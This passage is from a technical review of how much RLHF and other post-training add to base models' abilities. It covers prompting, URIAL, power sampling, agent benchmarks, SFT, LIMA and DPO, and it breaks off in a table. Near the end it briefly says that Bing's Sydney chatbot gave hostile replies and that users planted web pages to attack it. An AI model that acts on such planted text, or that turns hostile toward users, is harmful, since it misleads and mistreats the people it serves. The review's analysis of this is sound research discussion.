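| text-davinci-002 (tuned) | MultiArith | 17.7 | 78.7 | 93.0 |
| PaLM 540B (Google, base) | GSM8K | 12.5 | 43.0 | 56.9 |

The first two rows fit the elicitation view well. The tuned model did far better than GPT-3 when given only the short phrase, but worse when given worked examples. The tuning seems to have made the model respond better to a bare request without making it better at arithmetic. The third row fits less well, since text-davinci-002 beat GPT-3 by almost 49 points even with worked examples. Kojima and colleagues note that there was little public information about how the two tuned models' training data differed, so this gain could have come from almost any part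 of the training.

The exact wording matters less than whether the prompt encourages reasoning. On text-davinci-002, starting the answer with "First," gave 77.3%, while "Don't think. Just feel." gave 18.8% and "Abrakadabra!" gave 15.5%. Model size matters a great deal. A phrase that encourages reasoning barely improved the accuracy of a GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters (from 1.5% to 2.3%) or the smallest PaLM (from 2.1% to 2.4% on GSM8K), presumably because their reasoning was too poor to help.

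Without any examples in the prompt, PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 43.0% to 70.1% when the researchers sampled 40 lines of reasoning for each problem and took the most common final answer. This method doesn't require an answer key, so a user could apply it to a problem they can't check. These are low scores on easy problems by today's standards, but in 2022, 70.1% was well above the 55% that Kojima and colleagues quote for a GPT-3 fine-tuned on such problems and paired with a second model to check its solutions.

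### A fixed preamble

Most requests to an assistant need longer answers than arithmetic problems do. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) used a single preamble, which they call URIAL, to try to make base models answer all kinds of requests. The preamble describes a helpful, honest and polite assistant, then gives three sample requests with responses. The requests are about renewable energy, how a detective should question a suspect, and torturing a friend who stole money. The response to the last one gently declines to help. The preamble is 1,011 tokens long and stays the same for every user request. The user's request comes after it, and the model continues the document with a response.

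The team tested this on 1,000 requests. GPT-4 rated the responses to 800 of them from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factual accuracy, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT rated the other 200, which were attempts to provoke harmful responses, for safety. These are the averages over all six qualities:

| Base model | Simple template | URIAL | Tuned version of the same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 (RLHF) |
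| Mistral-7B | not given | 4.63 | 4.44 (SFT) |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 (RLHF) |

The 70-billion-parameter model's safety score rose from 1.50 to 4.96, which inflates its average gain somewhat. Without safety, its average still rose from about 3.7 to 4.7, slightly above the RLHF version's 4.6. The 0.07 gap between URIAL and RLHF in the table is too small to mean much, particularly with another language model as the judge. A good preamble therefore seems to have brought this base model to about the level of the RLHF version.

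Comparing individual tokens helps explain why so little text was enough. Lin and colleagues took responses from the RLHF version of Llama-2-7B and checked, at each position, how the base model ranked the token that the RLHF version had chosen. The base model ranked it first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens it ranked lower were often stylistic, such as "However" and "Thank", and clustered near the start of the response. The team takes this as support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, the idea that tuning mostly teaches a way of talking to users. The measure is limited because the base model always continued from text the RLHF version had written. One different token early on can turn a refusal into an answer or a guess into a calculation, so a small share of tokens could still account for a large difference in results.

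URIAL is stronger evidence that models can do without further training than that they can do without human preferences. The team modelled the sample responses on ChatGPT's style, with numbered points and a friendly summary, and suggests that ChatGPT learned this style from human feedback. They took the description of the assistant from Llama-2-chat, an RLHF model. So developers had already used human preferences to find out what a good response looks like, and the preamble conveys the result in about 670 words. The open models also remained weak at coding and mathematics with or without URIAL, and the team does not recommend URIAL as a replacement for tuning in every case.

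### Sampling from a sharpened distribution

A model's first response is a random draw, and the correct response may be one it would produce only sometimes. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, changed how they drew the response and left both the prompt and the weights alone. They wanted to sample from the power distribution, which raises the base model's probability for each complete response to a power α and then rescales:

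p_α(y) = p(y)^α / Z

Here p(y) is the probability the base model assigns to response y, and Z makes the new probabilities add up to one. Karan and Du used α = 4, so a response that was twice as probable as another becomes 2⁴ = 16 times as probable.

The power distribution is a special case of the RLHF optimum, which multiplies the old probability by exp(reward/β). Since p^α equals p × exp((α − 1) log p), the reward here is the model's own log-probability and β is 1/(α − 1), or one third for α = 4. The base model's confidence replaces human ratings. That should help when confident responses tend to be correct, but hurt when the most likely answer is a popular misconception, as with the old dog and new tricks.

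Lowering the temperature differs from sampling from the power distribution because it sharpens each token's probabilities separately. In a variation on Karan and Du's example, a model begins its solution with step A 40% of the time and then always finishes the same way. It begins with step B 60% of the time and then splits evenly between two endings, so each full solution through B has a probability of 30%. With α = 4, the power distribution gives A a weight of 0.4⁴ = 0.0256 and B a weight of 2 × 0.3⁴ = 0.0162, and so chooses A about 61% of the time. Low-temperature sampling weights the first steps by 0.4⁴ and 0.6⁴, so it chooses A only about 16% of the time, even though the most probable complete solution begins with A.

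Computing Z exactly would mean adding up every possible response, which is out of the question. Karan and Du used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method from statistics that needs only the ratio between two probabilities, so Z cancels. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens.
2. The algorithm picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything from there to the end of the block.
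3. The algorithm compares the new version with the old one. It always keeps a new version that scores better, and sometimes keeps one that scores worse. The score corrects for the fact that the model is more likely to propose some rewrites than others.
4. After ten such attempts, the model moves on to the next block.

If the base model proposes rewrites by ordinary sampling, the chance of keeping one that is half as probable as the current text is (1/2)^(α−1), or one in eight when α = 4. Karan and Du sampled the proposals at a low temperature, which makes this formula more complicated. The procedure does not check whether an answer is right.

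They compared the results with those of the same models trained on MATH's training problems using GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. The scores below are the percentages of problems solved with a single final response. MATH500 is a set of 500 MATH problems, HumanEval has 164 short programming tasks, and GPQA consists of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

| Model | Test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | After GRPO |
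|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GPQA | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |

Power sampling came within four points of reinforcement learning on MATH500 and beat it on HumanEval, though GRPO had trained these models on mathematics and not on code. More than half of the improvement on MATH500 came from low temperature alone, which costs nothing. So ordinary sampling is a poor baseline, and studies that compare a trained model with it will overstate what training added. (The two models' identical scores under ordinary sampling on HumanEval and GPQA may be a coincidence or an error in the table, so the gains there are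 less certain.)

The trained models in this comparison had learned from mathematics problems, so it is better evidence about whether reinforcement learning is necessary than about whether human preferences are. It also provides little evidence that sampling can turn a base model into a general assistant. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4-turbo judges a model's responses to everyday requests against its own, power sampling raised the win rate of Qwen2.5-7B from 7.1% to only 8.6%.

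Karan and Du estimate that their method generates 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling for a typical MATH500 response of 679 tokens. By their formula, this multiple grows in proportion to response length, so it would be 40 at their limit of 3,072 tokens. Later work tries to reduce the extra computation. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) derives a less compute-intensive approximation from low-temperature sampling, and *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) concentrates the rewriting on positions where the model's next-token probabilities are most spread out.

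*What Fundamentally Does Reinforcement Learning Do?*, a short commentary, cautions that the evidence relies heavily on Qwen2.5, which can behave unusually, and may not apply to other model families. The third model that Karan and Du tested, Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, was already tuned to follow instructions, so its results can't show whether the evidence applies to other base models.

### Long, open-ended tasks

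Each of these problems ends after one response. A person who asks a model to repair a server or build a website wants it to run commands, read the results and keep going until the job is done, and base models have done much worse at this.

METR (2024), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, tested several versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks, such as building a simple web server, fixing a faulty machine, and answering hard questions with the help of the web. A simple program passed the model's commands to a computer and returned the output. The base model, with examples of an agent at work in its prompt, succeeded on 5 ± 2% of the tasks. The version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded on 30 ± 6% with the same program. METR notes that this gain is about as large as that from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4.

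On exam questions with good prompts, the base and RLHF versions of GPT-4 had been about equal. The gap may be larger here partly because small differences in reliability multiply over many steps. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 50 steps without error about 61% of the time, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time does so about 8% of the time. On real tasks, a model can do better than this by noticing and fixing its mistakes. But a base model that has made a mistake is continuing a document that contains one, and the most likely continuation may not correct it.

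The 5% probably underestimates what the base model could do. METR spent only a day or two on its prompt and expects that better results are possible. It also picked some kinds of task after checking that an agent built on GPT-4 Turbo, a tuned model, could complete a few of them. METR measured OpenAI's post-training as a whole, so the 25-point gap doesn't show how much the human comparisons contributed.

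Newer base models have done better on at least one kind of long task. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) tested two families of models, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and MiMo-V2.5, on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of 500 real faults in software projects that the model has to find and fix. In one family, the base model fixed 34.2% and the post-trained model 49.4%. In the other, the figures were 37.7% and 74.0%. The base and post-trained models used different programs to do the tasks, so the gaps only roughly measure the effect of post-training. The base models could already do several parts of the work, such as editing and testing code, but the Qwen base model was weak at recovering from errors, refining its fix and finishing the job.

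Fixing about a third of the faults shows that base models can do some long tasks, but the post-trained versions fix many more. Some of that gap might be closed without reinforcement learning. *No Second Run* (2026) reports 68.95% on the same test for 801-30B-A3B after a round of SFT and no reinforcement learning. The SFT used 6.33 billion tokens, which is light only by the standards of current post-training, so the model was no longer an unmodified base model.

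### Assistant text in pretraining data

Newer base models also have an advantage over GPT-3, which learned from text written before ChatGPT existed. Alibaba released Qwen2.5 almost two years after ChatGPT. By then the web contained many conversations in which an assistant works through a question, and developers could deliberately add more to the training data.

Developers now also train models on selected material between pretraining and post-training, a stage called midtraining. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) gives an open recipe for midtraining that prepares a model to work as an agent. The SFT that follows used about 430,000 records of agents at work, most of them generated by an existing model, GLM-5.2. Such records are easy to produce in bulk, and a developer could use them earlier in training and release the result as a base model.

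The GPT-3 results are the least likely to reflect training on assistants' text, but they are also among the weakest. GPT-3 scored 19% on simple arithmetic problems when the prompt contained no worked examples. The strong results on competition mathematics and software faults come from models that may have learned from assistants' text. Those models could have done better because of larger and better pretraining, imitation of assistants, or both.

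Even in the worst case, though, the newer models learned by predicting text, and human preferences could have influenced them only indirectly, through text written by AI assistants. To measure how much that text contributes, a developer could pretrain the same model twice, once with the assistant-written text and once with other material of similar quality in its place, and give both versions the same problems described in words.

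## Training on demonstrations alone

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on example responses, without RLHF's comparisons or reinforcement learning, and depends on humans only when people write the examples. The InstructGPT team's raters preferred the RLHF model to its SFT version about 73% of the time, so demonstrations alone had not given those raters everything they wanted. How well demonstrations teach problem solving is a separate question, and the answer depends a good deal on whether researchers counted correct answers or asked a judge which response was better.

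### What the SFT loss rewards

SFT uses the same loss as pretraining. For a prompt x and a demonstrated response with tokens y₁ to y_T, the loss is

−[log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log π(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_(T−1))]

Each term uses the probability π that the model assigns to the next token of the demonstration, given the prompt and the demonstration so far. A token assigned a probability of 90% adds about 0.11 to the loss, and a token assigned 1% adds about 4.61. Developers usually count only the response tokens in the loss, so the model learns to answer prompts rather than write them.

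The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The derivative of the loss with respect to a token's score is π − 1 for the demonstrated token and π for any other token, where π is the probability the model gave that token. A training step therefore raises the demonstrated token's score in proportion to one minus its probability, and lowers every other token's score in proportion to that token's probability. If the model already expected the demonstrated token, the step has almost no effect. Lin and colleagues found that most tokens in an RLHF model's responses were already the base model's first choice, which suggests that most of the training effect would come from a minority of tokens.

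The loss also weights every token equally. In a 200-token solution to an arithmetic problem, the digit that makes the answer right or wrong contributes only one of the 200 terms in the loss, and many of the others come from wording and layout. A model can therefore lower its loss considerably by learning what a solution looks like and still get the digit wrong.

A model that imitates its demonstrators perfectly is only as accurate as they are. Averaged over many demonstrations, the loss equals a constant plus KL(p ‖ π), where p is the distribution of the demonstrators' responses and π is the model's, so it is smallest when the two match. If the demonstrators are right 70% of the time on some kind of problem, a perfect imitator is too. RLHF doesn't aim to match the demonstrators. With the reward gap of 1 and the β of 0.5 from the earlier example, raters who favour the right answer would move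 this model from 70% to about 95%, and raters who favour the wrong one would move it to about 24%. Imitation can't exceed its demonstrators in this way, but it also isn't exposed to raters' mistakes. A developer who wants a better imitator has to find better demonstrators or have someone judge the responses and discard the worse ones.

### From familiar tasks to new ones

A user's problem is almost never among the training prompts, so SFT is useful only if what the model learns carries over to new prompts. Two teams tested this in 2021, before InstructGPT.

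Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, started from a Google base model with 137 billion parameters. They sorted 62 datasets into 12 clusters by type of task and wrote ten templates for each dataset that turned its examples into instructions, such as "Is the sentiment of this movie review positive or negative?" To test the model on one cluster, they tuned a separate copy on the others, so the copy tested on natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another) was not tuned on any inference dataset. With no solved examples in the prompt, the tuned model, FLAN, beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. On ten datasets it beat GPT-3 even when GPT-3 had examples. Both counts use the template that did best on separate development data.

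Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) got a similar result in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* with T0, a much smaller model of 11 billion parameters. They held out four types of task from training and let 36 contributors word the prompts as they liked, as long as a fluent English speaker new to the task would understand them. T0 matched or beat GPT-3, which is about 16 times larger, on 9 of the 11 held-out datasets. Training on more wordings per dataset also raised the median score and made the results depend less on a prompt's phrasing, which is useful for people who type a problem once in their own words.

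The leading explanation is that the model learns to treat the prompt as an instruction. Doing the task the prompt describes lowers the loss on every dataset, so the model can learn this one general behavior instead of a separate rule for each dataset. The advantage of the general behavior grows as the instructions become more varied. Pretraining has probably prepared the model for this, since the web contains many tasks with their solutions, such as pages of trivia questions with answers. Sanh and colleagues stayed neutral on this explanation because other researchers had questioned how much the meaning of a prompt matters.

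Further experiments by Wei and colleagues mostly support it. When they trained the model on the same inputs and outputs without instructions, or with only the task and dataset names in front, it did substantially worse on held-out tasks, so practice at many tasks was not enough by itself. Adding task clusters kept improving average performance, up to the seven they tried, though the sentiment cluster contributed almost nothing. Training with instructions improved held-out performance in models of 68 and 137 billion parameters but harmed it in models with 8 billion or fewer, perhaps because learning the training tasks used up the smaller models' capacity.

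FLAN improved little over its base model on tasks already laid out as text to complete. On seven tasks that tested commonsense or working out what a pronoun refers to, most of them in this format, FLAN beat the base model on only three. The elicitation view predicts this result, because a base model can complete text without an instruction.

These experiments used no human preference data, and they show that training on demonstrations can make a model respond to kinds of tasks the demonstrations did not cover. But the held-out tasks were mostly short. Sanh and colleagues gave T0 a list of possible answers and took the one it assigned the highest probability, so it did not have to write a solution. Neither team's main held-out tests included mathematical word problems. In the InstructGPT comparison, versions of GPT-3 tuned on these two collections did worse on requests from OpenAI's customers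 than a version tuned on contractors' demonstrations.

### A thousand demonstrations

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked how few demonstrations are enough to train an assistant. They fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 1,000 examples, totaling about 750,000 tokens. The examples included 400 question-and-answer pairs from Stack Exchange, 200 wikiHow articles, 150 stories and poems from Reddit, and 50 examples from a collection of language tasks. The team wrote the responses for the other 200 in the uniform tone of a helpful assistant.

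Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, also called LIMA, with other assistants on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's response at least as good as that of text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 65% of the time. The figure was 58% against Google's Bard, 46% against Anthropic's Claude and 43% against GPT-4, whose response they preferred the other 57% of the time. LIMA also did better than the same base model when the team fine-tuned it on 52,000 examples instead.

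In tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, using 16 times as many examples of the same kind did not improve the responses, as rated by ChatGPT, while filtering the examples for quality raised the rating by half a point on a six-point scale. More varied prompts also helped. The best evidence that the model already had the abilities comes from conversation. LIMA's training examples included no conversations with more than one exchange, and 15 of its 42 responses in ten test conversations failed. After the team added 30 sample conversations to the training data, 1 of 46 failed. Thirty conversations seem far too few to teach a model to converse from scratch.

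Zhou and colleagues designed LIMA to test their superficial alignment hypothesis. The hypothesis is that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment, meaning instruction tuning and RLHF, teaches it which formats to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for alignment. They took LIMA's results as strong support for the hypothesis.

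LIMA was trained without a reward model or reinforcement learning, but human preferences still shaped it. The team took the highest-scoring questions from Stack Exchange and the top answer to each, if that answer scored at least 10, so users' votes had already identified the best answers. It chose the Reddit pieces by hand from the most upvoted. It also decided when to stop training by reading responses to 50 further prompts, because the usual measure, how well the model predicts held-out text, got worse as the responses got better. The InstructGPT team had noticed the same thing with its own demonstrations. LIMA is therefore good evidence that a developer can do without a reward model and reinforcement learning, but weaker evidence that it can do without people's judgements of which responses are good.

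It is weaker still as evidence about solving problems. The test prompts included requests for parenting advice, recipes and a comedy routine, and the team measured which response people preferred and whether it met the prompt's requirements. (One group of researchers wrote the training prompts and another wrote most of the test prompts, but the two had been in significant contact, so the tests may also have resembled the training data more than a stranger's requests would.)

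### Testing the superficial alignment hypothesis

Raghavendra and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, compared preference with correctness. They fine-tuned one copy of a base model on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 examples from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. GPT-4o then compared the two models' responses to GSM8K test questions, using LIMA's judging prompt. The model trained on LIMA's examples won more of the comparisons, even though a significant number of its answers were wrong.

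The judge was a language model. A careful person with an answer key would presumably have chosen differently, but few raters have one. A model's win rate can therefore rise merely because its responses look better, whether the win rate is used as evidence for RLHF or for SFT.

According to Vergara-Browne and colleagues, Raghavendra's team and Lambert object to the hypothesis mainly because many tasks take a large amount of fine-tuning or other post-training to reach the maximum score. If the base model already had the ability, a few examples should bring its score close to that maximum, so the critics conclude that the hypothesis is incomplete. SFT on a large scale can achieve things that nobody has shown with 1,000 examples. For example, the SFT that let 801-30B-A3B fix about 69% of the software faults in SWE-bench Verified used more than 8,000 times as many tokens as LIMA's.

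Vergara-Browne and colleagues answer with their measure of program length. The measure depends on the target score, so a model can need little information to do a task well and a great deal to do it almost perfectly. The hypothesis is then only that a short program is enough for a high score on many difficult tasks. Nobody can compute the shortest possible program in general, so the team built programs in several ways and used the length of the shortest one they found for each score as an upper limit. Some programs contained a prompt, some contained demonstrations for fine-tuning the model, and others contained changes to its weights.

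In the second kind, the program stores the demonstrations in compressed form, using the model itself to compress them. A token to which the model gives probability p then takes about −log₂ p bits, which is the SFT loss on that token, measured in bits instead of natural logarithms. The lower the probability the model gives a demonstration, the more bits it takes to store, so the length of the program roughly measures how much information in the demonstrations the model could not already predict.

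The table gives some of the results. Translation scores are again BLEU, and IFEval tests whether a response follows instructions that a program can check.

| Task | Model | Result | Length of program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Olmo3-32B | 72.2% correct | 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) |
| GSM8K | Olmo3-32B | 78.4% correct | about 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes) |
| English to French | Olmo3-7B | 34.43 BLEU, up from 22.63 | 3,992 bits (about 500 bytes) |
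| IFEval | all three models tested | best score reached | slightly over 10 million bits (1.25 megabytes) |

Without such help, the three models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. About half a kilobyte was therefore enough for most of the gain in mathematics, and the next six points took about 275 times as much. Both sides of the argument can cite this result, because most of the ability was already in the model and took few bytes to bring out, while the rest took more and more. For Olmo3-7B on GSM8K, prompts gave the best results at the shortest lengths, fine-tuning on demonstrations at intermediate lengths, and stored weight changes at the longest.

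In the experiments, post-training shortened the programs and also raised the best scores the team could reach, which is harder to reconcile with a purely superficial view. For SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, the best score rose from 58.4% before post-training to 82.8% after it on GSM8K, and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval. A better search might have found higher scores for the pretrained version. The developers had also included training data for both tests in SmolLM3's post-training, so the gains look like the effect of plentiful practice on similar problems, and they don't show what human preferences contributed.

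The hypothesis also assumes that output format can be separated from ability, and *How Output Format Confounds Data Quality and Capability in Instruction Tuning* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this. The paper compares models trained on identical content in different output formats. On COPA, a test of cause and effect, training on answers as a raw span of text raised accuracy in that format by 43 points, while training on plain answers raised accuracy by only 4. On ARC, a set of science questions, training on the raw span raised accuracy by 66 points, while training on the same answers wrapped in JSON, a structured data format, lowered accuracy by 1.3. A small gain from SFT may therefore mean that the format was wrong for the task, and a large gain in one format may not carry over to another.

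In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) used probes to compare six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters with their post-trained versions. Probes are simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input. If a probe can tell true statements from false ones, the model contains the information, whether or not its answers use it. Some statements contained a negation, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", and others were plain facts. A separate task was to tell whether a person or an AI had written a German text.

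The table shows his results for two models, converted to percentages of pairs. Each pair contains either a true and a false statement, or a text by an AI and one by a person. The percentage is how often the model leans more towards "true" for the true statement than for the false one, or more towards "AI" for the AI's text than for the person's. Guessing gives 50%.

| Judgement | Model | Probe on base model | Base model's answers | Answers after SFT |
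|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negated statements | OLMo 2 7B | about 100 | 71 | 99 |
| Negated statements | Apertus 1.5 8B | about 100 | 27 | about 100 |
| Plain facts | OLMo 2 7B | 94 | 90 | 89 |
| Plain facts | Apertus 1.5 8B | 92 | 84 | 88 |
| Author of textbook summaries | OLMo 2 7B | at least 95 | 47 | 36 |
| Author of textbook summaries | Apertus 1.5 8B | at least 95 | 62 | 49 |

On negated statements, the base models contained the right answer but did not give it, and SFT fixed this almost completely. On plain facts, the answers were already close to the information the models contained, and SFT changed little. This pattern is close to a textbook case of elicitation. On authorship, however, SFT made both models' answers worse, and across all six families, post-training lowered the models' ability to tell the texts apart in 14 of 18 comparisons. Where Laubrock could follow the stages of training,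 most of this change had happened by the end of SFT, before any preference training.

So SFT can change which answer a model gives as well as how it phrases one, and the change involves more than the last step of processing. Laubrock built hybrids from the lower layers of one version of a model and the upper layers of another. The improvement on negated statements disappeared when the first 16 of 32 layers came from the base model and the rest from the SFT model. For textbook summaries, the important layers were even lower. Laubrock considers the evidence mixed. The models' representations of the texts changed little, which is largely consistent with the hypothesis, but post-training could make a judgement considerably better or worse.

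He also varied the demonstrations. Adding about 2,000 correctly labelled judgements of news texts to 20,000 ordinary conversations raised OLMo 2's score on unseen news texts from 42% of pairs to nearly all of them, and on textbook summaries from 47% to 84%. The same training lowered its score on short chat messages from 51% to 34%, because the features that mark AI writing in news did not mark it in the same way in chats. These are one-word judgements, not problems that need several steps of reasoning, but this kind of failure seems likely to be general, since correct demonstrations rarely settle which of their features the model should rely on.

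### The 2023 dispute over RLHF and ChatGPT

Shortly after ChatGPT's release, alignment researchers argued about how much RLHF had contributed to the product. Many had supported RLHF as safety research, and some now worried that it had mainly sped up AI development. Paul Christiano, who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI, defended that work in January 2023 in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued in part that RLHF mattered little commercially at the time because imitation works nearly as well.

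One commenter was baffled by this, writing that ChatGPT was an enormous success and that RLHF was roughly the only thing that separated it from GPT-3. The commenter estimated ChatGPT's effect on AI investment at about $10 billion and credited RLHF with most of it. Christiano replied that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly with users, made it easy to use, and released it to a public that had not noticed how good language models had become. He thought a version trained by supervised learning on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. He agreed that SFT was the worse method, but disagreed with the commenter about how much worse it was.

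Christiano's main evidence came from comparing OpenAI's text-davinci-002, trained with supervised learning, with text-davinci-003, trained with RLHF. He had seen side-by-side comparisons that suggested a real but modest difference. Another participant, who had used OpenAI's models most days for a year, had noticed a large improvement from the original GPT-3 to 002 and a much less clear one from 002 to 003.

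But this comparison does not isolate human preferences. According to a commenter who cited OpenAI's index of its models, the company seems to have fine-tuned 002 to imitate the model outputs that human reviewers had rated highest. If so, 003 adds a reward model and reinforcement learning to a model that human judgements had already shaped. If the two perform about equally well, reinforcement learning may be unnecessary, but the comparison does not test whether human judgements are needed. Commenters also suspected that OpenAI had trained the two differently in other ways.

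The participants disagreed about whether to call training on highly rated outputs reinforcement learning. One of them pointed out a practical difference between this method and training with a reward model. If reviewers put every sufficiently good response into one pile, a model that imitates the pile never learns to do better than a typical response in it, while a reward model can still distinguish good responses from very good ones.

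The larger step, from GPT-3 to 002, doesn't isolate the effect of training on demonstrations any better. As another commenter noted, 002 and 003 came from a newer base model, GPT-3.5. Better pretraining probably explains some of 002's lead over GPT-3 on arithmetic problems, which was almost 49 points even when both had worked examples.

The critic's best evidence was Sydney, a chatbot that Microsoft released in its Bing search engine in February and that became notorious for hostile replies. The critic argued that Microsoft had trained Sydney with the next best method after RLHF, and that the result was "economically unviable". If so, RLHF had made the difference in whether a chatbot was commercially viable.

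However, the critic acknowledged that the claim about Sydney's training rested on guesses by the writer Gwern. Another participant thought that, even if the guesses were right, Microsoft had simply done the supervised training badly. Sydney repeated itself a great deal, while 002 and Google's LaMDA did not, even though neither had gone through RLHF. The critic was somewhat sceptical but accepted that poor data was a plausible explanation. Sydney also searched the web, and users tried to plant pages for it to find, an attack that ChatGPT did not face. Sydney is a single product with unknown training and several other peculiarities, so it can't settle the question.

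LIMA appeared a few months later and gave somewhat better evidence for Christiano's side. A model trained on 1,000 demonstrations matched or beat text-davinci-003 in 65% of comparisons. The base models differed, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method either. Zhou and colleagues also warned that LIMA was less robust than commercial products, because an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt could often lead to a weak response. It responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, which would be a poor record for a public product.

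This fits a suggestion from the 2023 discussion that might reconcile the two sides. One participant guessed that SFT and RLHF differ modestly in how well they produce good responses and more in how well they avoid bad ones. A company offering a chatbot to millions of people has to care about the chatbot's worst responses, because a few can cause a scandal. Another participant, who generated five answers at a time and kept the best, said the worst ones did not matter for that use. When the user can check the answer to a problem, pass@5 is the relevant measure, and avoiding bad responses matters much less.

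RLHF could therefore have made ChatGPT viable, as the critic claims, while adding little ability, as Christiano claims. People complained that Sydney was hostile, repetitive and open to abuse, not that it failed to solve problems. The best controlled evidence on problem solving from that period is OpenAI's comparison of InstructGPT with its SFT baseline. Raters clearly preferred the model trained with reinforcement learning, but the version without pretraining text mixed back in scored lower than the SFT model on four of the five standard tests discussed earlier. Longer answers may account for some of the drop, but the comparison gives no sign that training on human preferences generally made the model better at finding correct answers than training on demonstrations had.

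## Training on comparisons made without human raters

A model trained to imitate demonstrations can at best match them, but training on comparisons can improve it further. Since InstructGPT, developers have gotten comparisons from language models, automatic checks, and a rule that picks the winner regardless of what the responses say. Some models trained on these comparisons solve considerably more math and coding problems than they did after SFT, so comparisons can help with problem solving even when no person makes them. Human preferences may still have influenced these models indirectly, by shaping the models that wrote or judged the responses.

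### AI feedback

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic replaced some human raters with a language model in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They wrote a list of principles for an assistant's behaviour, which they called a constitution. The assistant responded to harmful requests, then criticised and revised its responses using the principles, and the team fine-tuned it on the revisions. A language model then read pairs of responses and picked the one that fitted a principle better. The team trained the reward model on these choices instead of human comparisons of harmlessness, but still used human comparisons of helpfulness.

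In *RLAIF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google trained some models on AI labels and others on human labels. Human raters liked the two groups' summaries and helpful dialogue about equally. An AI judge can therefore replace human raters when the aim is to produce responses that people like, but these tasks mostly have no right or wrong answer.

Agreement is weaker on single pairs. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that GPT-4 agrees with human annotators about 65% of the time. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, though on different prompts. Random disagreements tend to average out over many thousands of pairs, but a consistent bias, such as a preference for long responses, does not.

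### Direct preference optimization

Most of the experiments that follow use DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). It follows in a few steps from the formula for the RLHF optimum:

π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z

So a model's own probabilities, compared with those of its starting model, imply a reward. The term β log Z is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in the difference between two rewards, which is all the Bradley–Terry model uses. Putting that difference into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss, where y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ the rejected one:

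−log σ(β × [log(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻))])

Developers can minimize this on a fixed collection of pairs, much as in SFT, so the model doesn't have to generate anything during training.

Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is about 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training makes the preferred response twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely, the loss falls to about 0.63. It falls by the same amount if the preferred response becomes half as likely and the rejected one an eighth as likely. DPO can therefore lower the loss while making the preferred response less likely.

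The derivation doesn't depend on who chose y⁺, and the choice doesn't even require a judge.

### Delta learning

Geng and colleagues train a student model to prefer a stronger model's response to a weaker model's, without checking which response is better. They call the difference in quality between the two responses the delta, and hypothesize that it can improve a student that already writes better responses than either of the other models.

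A toy experiment illustrates this. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, averaged 5.9 bold headings per response. SFT on responses with three headings reduced the average to 4.4, as expected from imitation. DPO that preferred three headings over two raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word a heading. Reversing the preference reduced it to 1.1, and pairing responses with equal numbers of headings barely changed the original average. From the pairs that preferred three headings over two, the model learned to write more headings, but the pairs set no limit on how many.

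For a realistic test, the team used Tülu 3, an openly documented set of models and training data. Its developers had taken responses from many strong models, paid about $10,000 for GPT-4o to score them, and used DPO on an 8-billion-parameter model that had been through SFT. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the SFT model but replaced the responses and dropped the judge. The larger teacher's response always won. These are the results in per cent, where HumanEval+ is HumanEval with more tests per task:

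| Preference data | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval+ | Average of 11 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 76.0 | 31.2 | 79.8 | 57.2 |
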